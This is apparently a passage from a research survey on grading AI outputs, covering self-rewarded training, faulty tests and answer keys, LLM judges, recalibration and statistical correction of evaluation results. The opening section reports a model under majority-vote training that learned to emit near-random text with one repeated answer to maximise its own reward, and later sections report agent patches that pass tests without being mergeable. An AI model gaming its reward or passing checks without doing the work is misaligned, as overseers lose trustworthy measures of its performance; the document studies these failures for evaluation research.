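A grade can also determine what a model learns. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems normally rewards answers that match an answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the model's own majority vote instead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each problem 32 times, and they rewarded every answer that matched the most common one.

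At first this worked well. At its best, the model had about twice its original accuracy on three sets of competition problems it hadn't trained on. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained with the real answers.

On the third set, 17,398 competition problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training with real answers continued to bring gradual improvement. As accuracy fell, the reward that the model earned from its own votes jumped. The researchers found that the outputs were nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer, whatever the problem was. Such outputs earn the full reward because all 32 answers agree.

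#### Why it improves first

*Co-RL* (2026) works out the early stage mathematically for problems with two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Let p be the model's chance of giving the right one. The model answers K times, where K is odd, and C of those answers are right. The average push that training gives towards the right answer is

G(p) = E[ sign(C − K/2) · √(C(K − C)) / K ]

The sign is +1 when the majority is right and −1 when it is wrong. The square root is zero when all the answers agree, since the training then has no reason to favour one over another, and it is largest when they are nearly evenly split. The chance of a right answer then changes at the rate

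dp/dt = η · p · (1 − p) · G(p)

where η sets the speed of learning. With three answers per problem, G(p) works out as √2 · p(1 − p)(2p − 1). At p = 0.6 this is +0.07, and at p = 0.4 it is −0.07. A problem that the model gets right 60% of the time moves towards 100%, and one that it gets right 40% of the time moves towards zero.

Overall accuracy can rise or fall, depending on the mix of problems. If 70 problems start at 60% and 30 start at 40%, average accuracy rises from 54% to 70%. If 30 start at 60% and 70 start at 40%, it falls from 46% to 30%.

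When there are more than two possible answers, the tipping point can be lower. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on majority votes drives the model towards whichever answer was most likely at the start. A right answer with a 30% chance can therefore win if each wrong answer is less likely. The early gains come from making the model more consistent on problems where it already tended towards the right answer.

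#### Why it collapses

This account predicts that accuracy will level off, but it doesn't explain why a model would end up giving the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the collapse to changes that affect all problems at once. A change that makes the model favour a certain number or format everywhere earns a little reward on every problem, so training can strengthen it faster than a change that is rewarded for improving agreement on just one problem.

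In the paper's experiments, blocking the shared change prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Collapse was worse with larger training sets, which fits the failure on Shafayat and colleagues' largest set. However, their model also collapsed on a smaller set when they trained it for longer. In a full neural network, another shared change took the place of the blocked one, and accuracy still suffered.

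Researchers disagree about how serious these problems are. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that rewards from majority votes track rewards from verified answers, but acknowledges earlier findings that such training can collapse, reinforce a model's existing preferences or lose a correct answer when the majority is wrong. *Co-RL* has models learn from each other's votes instead of their own. That should help when the models make different mistakes, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that different mistakes are far from guaranteed.

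Shafayat and colleagues' simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy peaks, which they detect by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers. They can't use the model's own reward to decide when to stop, because it kept rising after accuracy began to fall.

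## Are tests, answer keys and human ratings a sound standard?

A calibration error compares scores with outcome labels, so mistakes in the labels look like mistakes in the scores.

### How wrong labels change a calibration error

Suppose a perfectly calibrated scorer gives each of 100 patches a score of 0.80, and 80 of them are correct. The tests wrongly reject 16 of the correct patches and wrongly accept 2 of the 20 incorrect ones, so 66 patches pass and the scorer seems 14 points overconfident. A scorer that gave each patch 0.66 would seem perfectly calibrated, although its scores would be 14 points too low.

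In general,

measured success rate = q · (1 − a) + (1 − q) · b

where q is the true share of correct outputs, a is the share of correct outputs with a "wrong" label, and b is the share of wrong outputs with a "correct" label. In the example, this is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.66.

Labels can distort calibration even when both kinds of error are equally common. If a and b are both 0.10, a perfectly calibrated scorer gets these results:

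| Score and true success rate | Measured success rate | How the score looks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 too high |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | Correct |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 too low |

The scores look too extreme at both ends of the scale. These labels also make a scorer's ranking look worse than it is. If half of the outputs are correct, a scorer that gives every correct output 1 and every wrong one 0 gets an AUROC of only 0.90.

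Label errors that match the scorer's errors are more dangerous because they hide its mistakes. Suppose a judge scores each of ten polished answers at 0.90, but only six are correct. Human raters approve those six and three of the four wrong ones, so their approval rate is also 0.90. The measured calibration error is then zero instead of the real 0.30.

### Patches that pass the tests but aren't ready to merge

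In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged as is. Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so this is weaker evidence against the tests than it sounds.

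None of the other four came with adequate tests of its own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one didn't implement the core function correctly. METR roughly estimated that a passing patch needed another 26 minutes of human work on average. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison with project maintainers as the reviewers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI patches, most of which had passed the tests, for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

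To allow for this inconsistency, METR divides each acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 points lower than the test scores, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment.

The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, so the 50% in the example could be between 43% and 63%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

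Some rejections were about style, but others were for patches that broke other code or didn't fix the bug. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would fail half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes using the test results and 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions, although METR warns that these estimates are unstable.

The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would. The gap may therefore differ in size for current models and for agents that can revise their work.

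### Tests that are too weak or too strict

Some patches that pass the tests are wrong. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, partly by generating plausible but wrong patches and writing tests to catch them. The new tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Two earlier studies, summarised in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), found lower rates of wrong patches that passed, 7.8% and 12.75%, in smaller groups of systems.

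Other tests reject correct patches. One task in SWE-bench Verified concerns a date selector in Django, a web framework, that crashed when a request contained a very large year. The bug report doesn't specify what the selector should return instead of crashing, but the hidden test accepts only the text "0-0-0". A patch that returns the date as submitted, which is how the selector already handles other invalid dates, fixes the crash but fails the test.

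In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two LLM judges to look for overly strict tests, and flagged a task when both judges thought a reasonable, correct patch could fail. On tasks whose status was already known from human audits and agents' results, the pair caught 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The judges then flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro.

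To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the SWE-bench Verified tests flagged as too strict, and 61% of 2,186 failed patches then passed. Some of these patches were probably wrong. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches on those tasks also passed.

These results conflict with the assumption in METR's study that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR checked 27 issues and found an exception on only one, but it hadn't chosen those issues at random. If exceptions are more common than that, the real gap between tests and maintainers is smaller than 24 points.

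Human reviewers have also found many faulty tasks. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review classed 200 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro as broken. Software engineers, five per suspect task, found 249. They named overly weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the automated review.

Overly strict tests could explain part of the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured on 100 tasks from this benchmark, but probably not all of it. Suppose that 35 of the tasks had overly strict tests, that Claude failed all 35, and that 61% of those failed patches were actually correct. Claude's true success rate would then be 48% instead of the measured 27%, still well below its average estimate of 61%.

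### What checks by ordinary code can settle

A test result is also a quality score, produced by ordinary code. Code can check that a program runs, that a reply contains every required field, or that a number matches the expected one. Such a check takes little compute, normally gives the same result every time, and isn't affected by a confident tone. But it covers only the rules someone has written, so patches with poor documentation can pass.

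A check is informative only if wrong outputs pass it less often than right ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers changes that coding agents made to speed up software. In 17 of 28 merged changes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence that the change worked. SWE-bench avoids this problem because its tests for each bug fail on the old code.

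The share of tests passed is also easy to misread. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports on SWE-CoWork, a benchmark that places agents in a simulated software company where 26 colleagues hold different parts of the requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but fully completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments. A gap like this can come from arithmetic alone, since an agent with a 63% chance of passing each of six independent tests will pass all six only about 6% of the time.

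### Three passed tests

Passing a few tests is better evidence of quality for code than for prompts, according to *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*, a May 2026 study of 700 pieces of conventional code and 700 prompts. Language models wrote all of them for the same 70 tasks, such as recognising valid phone numbers, and the researchers ran each one on about 100 cases. Most of the code worked either every time or never, while many of the prompts worked almost every time.

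After a passes and b failures, the probability of each possible success rate θ is

P(θ | results) ∝ P(θ) · θᵃ · (1 − θ)ᵇ

where P(θ) is how common that success rate was among similar programs before the tests. Three passes multiply this starting probability by θ³. That rules out code that never works, but it hardly separates a perfect prompt (1.00) from one that works 90% of the time (0.73). The table shows the effect with made-up starting probabilities:

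| True success rate | Code, before | Code, after three passes | Prompt, before | Prompt, after three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 96% | 20% | 34% |
| 90% | 2% | 3% | 50% | 61% |
| 50% | 3% | 1% | 25% | 5% |
| 0% | 45% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

After the same three passes, the code is almost certainly perfect, while the prompt probably isn't.

The difference may be smaller for current models. With GPT-5-mini, the prompts' success rates looked more like those of code than they did with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also made better predictions for prompts when they started from the results of similar prompts on similar tasks, rather than treating all success rates as equally likely.

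The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the cases the program will face. Developers usually choose tests by hand, and a patch to a large program can work in the cases they thought of and fail in others. Passing three tests is therefore weaker evidence of correctness for such a patch than for a short function that recognises phone numbers.

### Errors in the answer key

Answer keys can be wrong even when experts write them. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

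Many of the answers were formulas, which can be hard to grade because the same formula can be written in many ways. The researchers therefore supplied values for the quantities in each problem and asked for a number, which code could compare with the key. Asking an LLM judge whether two formulas were equivalent would have added another source of error. For example, one problem asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light in a material. The researchers added the axion's mass and speed and the properties of the material.

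GPT-6 Astra, with web search, got 49 of the 50 answers right. At first it seemed to have made several other mistakes, but in every case the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was right under the corrected key. Two other problems did not specify all their conventions, so the key now allows for the choices the models made.

Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 4 of 100 problems. A model that solves 50 will appear to get about 52 wrong, but only 2 of those will be due to errors in the key. A model that solves 98 will appear to get about 6 wrong, and 4 of those will be due to errors in the key. If the better model accurately states 98% confidence, it will look overconfident by 4 points.

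Chandra and colleagues found the errors by checking cases where a strong model disagreed with the key. This method misses any error that the model shares with the key. A model is unlikely to give the same wrong answer as the key when the answers are long numbers, as in this benchmark, but this is more likely on multiple-choice questions, where models often choose the same wrong option. A numerical key also can't show whether the reasoning behind an answer was sound.

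### Human ratings and approval

Experts often disagree about complex work, as METR's maintainers and the physicians in the medical benchmarks did. Agreement can be higher when the question is narrower. In *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026), people judged whether a later code change fixed a problem with an earlier one. They agreed with a kappa of 0.77, and an LLM judge did about as well, at 0.78.

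Work that people approve may still need fixing later. Barnett followed 6,774 merged changes by coding agents and 5,044 human changes from the same projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. If a study used merging as its outcome label, all of these changes would count as successes.

There is some evidence that reviewers accept plausible work that is wrong. *Merged, Not Measured* reports that of 30 merged changes meant to speed up software, 18 met the researchers' standard for improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. Similarly, the students who rated answers for PEEM were generous about accuracy even with the correct answers in front of them. Neither study compared polished and clumsy versions of the same error, so they can't show that fluency persuaded people.

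An approval may come from an AI agent rather than a person. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 58% of the agent-written code changes that received a review were reviewed only by AI agents, 8% were reviewed only by people, and the rest were reviewed by both. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, but anyone who checks an LLM judge against recorded approvals may still be comparing one model's judgment with another's.

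### Judges that never receive the evidence

An LLM judge can also give a bad score because it lacks the evidence it needs. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes two such cases. The evidence may be outside the text, as when the judge must determine whether an agent really changed a file, or the verdict may depend on a fact the judge didn't learn in training. The paper proposes a judge that can inspect the agent's environment and look things up before deciding.

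*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* describes an AI system that was asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information to determine the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

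Paying for a better judge didn't make up for missing evidence. In the paper's tests of three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, the worst judge with the source text did much better than the best one without it. Feedback from a judge without the evidence could also make the work worse. In one experiment, a system revised its answers using comments from a judge that couldn't see the instructions, and the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling it to revise without any comments raised the share to 87%.

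Evidence can also go missing by accident. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined software that turned records of agents' work into text for LLM judges, which had to decide whether particular steps were mistakes. The software copied the agents' messages but left out all their tool calls. Many steps consisted only of a tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps under review were blank.

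The researchers gave five judges the text with and without the missing calls, cutting off each record at the step under review. They counted a step as flagged only if the judge called it a mistake in both of two runs. The table shows how many of 30 mistaken steps and 30 correct steps each judge flagged:

| Judge | Mistakes flagged, calls missing | Mistakes flagged, calls restored | Correct steps flagged, calls missing | Correct steps flagged, calls restored |
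|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 19 | 15 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 20 | 23 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 21 | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21 | 19 | 17 | 7 |

When the calls were missing, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged correct steps about as often as mistaken ones. Someone who looked only at the 22 mistakes it flagged might have thought it was working well. On every blank step, Claude Opus 5 replied at least once that it couldn't decide, but the analysis counted those replies as "no mistake flagged".

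The fault also made seeing the rest of the run seem much more helpful than it was. With the calls missing, Claude Opus 5 flagged 2 of the mistakes without the rest of the run and 17 with it. With the calls restored, the number rose only from 20 to 22.

Ordinary code didn't reliably catch such problems. The saved files matched their digital fingerprints, which showed only that nobody had changed them since the software wrote them. Two separately written checking programs reported that the data met all ten requirements in the researchers' plan. But when Xia and colleagues inserted a result for a tool call that didn't exist, both programs accepted it, because they checked that every call had a result but didn't check whether each result belonged to a call.

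The researchers chose this software because they already knew about the fault, so the study can't show how common such faults are. They recommend testing the software by giving it a step that contains only a tool call and checking that the call appears in the text that reaches the judge.

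## Can a poor score be corrected with labelled examples?

Labelled examples can correct the scale of a score, but if the score contains no information about which outputs are right, they can't make it separate right outputs from wrong ones. Developers then need a new score, which they can train if they have enough labels.

### Changing the numbers but not the order

Recalibration needs a set of outputs that have both a score and an outcome label. Software uses them to fit a curve that converts each score into a probability. In Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt, the curve has two adjustable numbers, a and b:

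new score = σ(a · ln(p / (1 − p)) + b)

Here p is the old score, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The software picks the a and b that make the observed labels most probable. A value of a between 0 and 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle, and a negative b lowers every score. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.73 and a score of 0.80 becomes 0.55.

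Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular shape for the curve, only that it never falls. The software sorts the outputs by score and treats each label as a success rate of 0 or 1. Wherever a group has a higher success rate than the next group up, it merges the two and averages them, and it repeats this until no rate is higher than the one above it. For example, with eight outputs:

| Old score | Label | New score |
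|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 |

The top two outputs get a score of 1 based on only two labels, which shows how easily this method can fit chance results. Notes from the programming library scikit-learn, copied on Gemfury, advise against using isotonic regression with far fewer than 1,000 labelled examples. Scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* says that, with either method, the labelled outputs should not be ones used to train the score.

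Both methods remove the overconfidence gap on the outputs used for fitting. In Platt scaling, the best b makes the average new score equal the share of correct outputs. In isotonic regression, each group's new score is the share of its outputs that are correct, so the average new score again equals the overall share of correct outputs.

Neither method can put an output above one that originally scored higher, unless Platt scaling fits a negative value for a, which reverses the whole ranking. Isotonic regression can raise the AUROC a little by turning wrongly ordered pairs into ties. If every output has the same score, as with Scorer A in the ten-patch example, both methods leave them all tied.

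Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, applied Platt scaling to eight scores for answers by Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. This reduced each score's calibration error to 0.02 or less. The scores still differed greatly in how well they ranked the answers, with AUROCs from 0.57 for the model's stated confidence to 0.88 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activity.

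The classifier's calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.006, but much of the original error came from two training choices that made it underconfident. The researchers gave correct answers less weight and graded the training answers more strictly than the test answers.

### When the base rate changes

A recalibrated score can become wrong again even if the grader's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a grader passes 90% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones:

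| Per 100 outputs | 70 correct | 30 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs that pass | 63 | 27 |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 12 | 28 |
| Share of passing outputs that are correct | 84% | 49% |

A team that collected its labels when 70% of outputs were correct would estimate that an output that passes has an 84% chance of being correct. If users then start asking harder questions and only 30% of outputs are correct, that estimate is 35 points too high.

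The team can adjust the probability without new labels if it knows the new base rate and the grader's two pass rates haven't changed:

new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate / odds at the old base rate)

Here the adjusted odds are (63/12) × (30/70) / (70/30) = 0.96, or a probability of 49%. In Platt scaling, the same adjustment lowers b by 1.69 and leaves a unchanged.

### Correcting an average

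The share of outputs that a grader passes is usually a biased estimate of the share that are correct. In the example above, the grader passes 75% of the outputs when 70% are correct and 55% when 30% are correct, so a 40-point improvement in correctness raises the pass rate by only 20 points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

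share correct = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

where p is the pass rate, q₁ the share of correct outputs that the grader passes, and q₀ the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. A 75% pass rate gives (0.75 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 70%, and a 55% pass rate gives 30%. The result could also supply the new base rate for the adjustment in the previous section.

With this grader, the raw pass rate overstates a model's accuracy when fewer than 80% of its outputs are correct and understates it when more than 80% are.

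#### What the estimated error rates add

Nobody knows q₁ and q₀ exactly. An evaluator estimates them from m₁ correct and m₀ wrong outputs that people have labelled, so the corrected average has three sources of uncertainty:

variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²

where θ is the corrected share and n is the number of outputs that only the grader has judged. Suppose the grader judges 1,000 outputs, and people label another 200, of which 140 are correct and 60 wrong. The raw result is 75% with a 95% margin of error of 3 points, which excludes the true value of 70%. The corrected result is 70% with a margin of 12 points. Grading millions more outputs would only reduce the margin to 10 points, because the uncertainty about the error rates remains.

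The human labels can also give an estimate without the grader. If the 200 labelled outputs are a random sample, their success rate has a margin of error of only 6 points, so here the grader makes the estimate worse. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came close to being worth using. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already worth using. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs has to be right at least 85% of the time to give a better estimate than the labels alone.

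#### Using the labels and the grader together

The correction wastes information because it uses the labelled outputs only to measure the grader's errors and ignores how many of them were correct. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, study a method called prediction-powered inference, which uses both:

share correct = L + λ · (p − p_L)

L is the share of labelled outputs that people judged correct, p_L is the grader's pass rate on those outputs, and p is its pass rate on the unlabelled ones. If the grader passes 75% of the labelled outputs but only 73% of the rest, the labelled sample was probably a little easier than the rest, so the estimate moves down. The number λ sets how far it moves. The basic method uses λ = 1, and a refined version, PPI++, picks the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance.

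Their variance formulas give these results for the example grader, with 200 random labels and unlimited grading:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Correction with estimated error rates | 10.2 points |
| Human labels alone | 6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 6.0 points |
| PPI++, λ = 0.56 | 5.4 points |

PPI++ is as precise as about 278 human labels without a grader. With a grader this inaccurate, unlimited free grading therefore saves 78 labels.

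The ranking of the methods changes if the labels are old. Suppose 70% of outputs were correct when the 200 labels were collected, but only 30% are now, and the grader's pass rate has fallen from 75% to 55%. Prediction-powered inference gives 0.70 + (0.55 − 0.75) = 50%, and PPI++ gives 59%. The correction gives the right answer, 30%, because it doesn't use the old base rate. Lee and colleagues found this pattern in simulations and therefore prefer the correction. A team that can label a fresh random sample has little reason to use the correction, because its margin of error is wider.

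#### When the grader treats models differently

The correction fails if the error rates have changed along with the base rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. The aim was to estimate how much more accurate Gemma 3 12B was than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large, one of two judges in the study, gave these results, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

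| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction, same error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

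In biology, Gemma was better than Qwen, but the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge could barely tell Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones, and did better with Qwen's. Youden's J (q₁ + q₀ − 1) was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates.

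Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with a confidence interval, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. But a good J doesn't guarantee an accurate correction. In mathematics, the two models' values were moderate (0.40 and 0.52) and differed by less than the margin of error, yet the shared correction produced a false lead for Qwen. These results cover only two subjects and two models, but they show that labels for one model's outputs may not be usable for another's.

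### Training a new score on outcomes

If a score ranks outputs badly, labelled examples are more useful for training a replacement than for correcting it. Alves and Vermeersch trained two kinds of score for deciding which answers software can act on and which should go to a person.

One kind of classifier works like the probes that forecast success from the prompt, but reads the model's activations at the end of the finished answer. The other kind reads only text, so it also works for proprietary models whose activations aren't available. Separate software turns the passage, the question and the answer into lists of numbers, and a statistical model uses these to predict whether the answer is right.

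Training used about 75,000 answers, and choosing the settings used another 13,000. Code labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference, so nobody had to grade them by hand, but this is only possible for questions with known answers. Fitting the classifier took less than two minutes once its inputs were ready.

The researchers then looked for the cut-off on each score that let through the most answers while keeping a target share of them correct. The model got 81% of the familiar questions right and 65% of the questions in six unfamiliar datasets.

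| Score | AUROC, familiar questions | Accepted at 90% accuracy | Accepted at 95% accuracy | Accepted at 95%, unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on internal activity | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Text-only model (random forest) | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 0.3% |
| Probabilities of the answer's words | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| The same model as judge | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
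| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Before rescaling, the judge and the stated confidence had calibration errors of 0.07, lower than those of the trained scores. Their values clustered near the base rate, which keeps calibration error low but leaves no cut-off that separates the safe answers from the rest. The text-only model and the word probabilities tied on AUROC, which covers the whole ranking, but differed at the 95% target, which depends only on the top-ranked answers.

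The classifier also made better use of reviewers' time. At the 95% target, 43% of the answers it sent to reviewers were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

#### Results on unfamiliar questions

On the six unfamiliar datasets, the classifier still ranked answers best, with an average AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.73 for the text-only models. But it could accept only a third as many answers at the 95% target, and even that required a new cut-off chosen with labels from those datasets.

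With the cut-off left at 0.5, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell from 95% to 88%. The researchers say they can't separate the effect of the lower base rate from that of changes in the scores. By a rough estimate from the published figures, the lower base rate explains most of the fall at this cut-off. It alone would have reduced the share to about 89% if the classifier had kept accepting the same proportions of right and wrong answers as before.

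The unfamiliar datasets all consisted of questions about a supplied passage, so they don't show what would happen with code or essays. About 98% of the original questions also came with a passage containing the answer. On the 164 questions that the model had to answer from its own knowledge, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.62 and the judge 0.66, too close to tell which was better. The judge was the same small model that wrote the answers, so a leading model might do much better. Egen AI, a consulting company, funded the study and employs its authors.

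### Predicting a range instead of a probability

For summaries and other open-ended writing, a score can instead predict the rating that a human or a more expensive check would give the output, with a range around the prediction.

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to build such ranges. In the method's simplest form, the evaluator takes n outputs with both a judge's score and a human rating, and sorts the absolute differences between the two from smallest to largest. For a 90% range, the evaluator picks the difference in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, then adds it to and subtracts it from each new score. With 99 labelled outputs, that is the 90th smallest difference. If it is 1.2 points, an output with a score of 3 gets a range from 1.8 to 4.2.

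On average, at least 90% of such ranges contain the human rating, however bad the judge is, because a bad judge gets wider ranges. With GPT-4o mini as the judge and a more elaborate version of the method, the ranges contained the human rating more than 90% of the time on all eight sets of ratings. Their average width was 1.15 points for the factual consistency of summaries and 3.82 points for one set of reasoning questions, which were rated from 1 to 5, so a range covering every possible rating would be 4 points wide.

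The guarantee requires the labelled and new outputs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A change in the base rate can break this assumption. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) extends the idea to several judges and states that it depends on the same assumption.

#### Sixteen labelled examples

Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, tried to predict ratings from 0 to 1 for long outputs such as summaries, translations and code. They either measured how much three outputs for the same request agreed or asked the model for its confidence. They then trained a statistical model to turn the resulting number into a predicted rating with a 95% range.

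The best measure of agreement had a typical error of 0.14, compared with 0.22 for an LLM judge that saw 16 rated examples. The error stopped falling after about 16 training examples. The researchers present this as a sign that the method needs little data, but it could equally mean that a single measure of agreement holds too little information for more labels to help. On some tasks nearly all outputs had similar ratings, so predicting the average every time would have worked well.

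The ranges were much too narrow. They should have contained the true rating 95% of the time, but those based on the best measure of agreement did so about 79% of the time, and those based on stated confidence only 6% to 16%. The researchers attribute this largely to their choice of statistical model. Another choice improved the ranges but made other results worse. Most of the ratings came from automatic metrics or another language model. On the one task with human ratings, the confidence-based predictions had an error of 0.26.

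### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Labels can also change the model that states the confidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtract a Brier penalty:

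reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong one with 90% confidence costs 0.81.

If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. Without the first term, the best expected reward for an answer would be −p(1 − p), and a model could get the maximum of zero by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

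The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to make the model uncertain. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets:

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
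| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Unlike recalibration, this training improved discrimination. The model's stated confidence went from useless to moderately useful for ranking, and most of that improvement remained on unfamiliar datasets. The calibration error on those datasets was still large, at 0.21.

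The fall in calibration error on HotpotQA is less impressive than it looks, because stating 62% confidence for every answer would also have been well calibrated. Doing so would have given a Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the trained model.

In a second experiment, with 15,000 mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects. The separate classifier ranked mathematics answers better than the new reward did, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. A variant that first learned from 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty matched the classifier and was the best calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training.

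### Choosing a cut-off from costs

Once a score is a calibrated probability, the costs of errors and reviews determine which outputs to accept. Suppose accepting a wrong output costs E, a review costs R, and reviewers catch every error. Accepting an output that has a chance p of being correct costs (1 − p) · E on average, so it is cheaper than a review when

p > 1 − R / E

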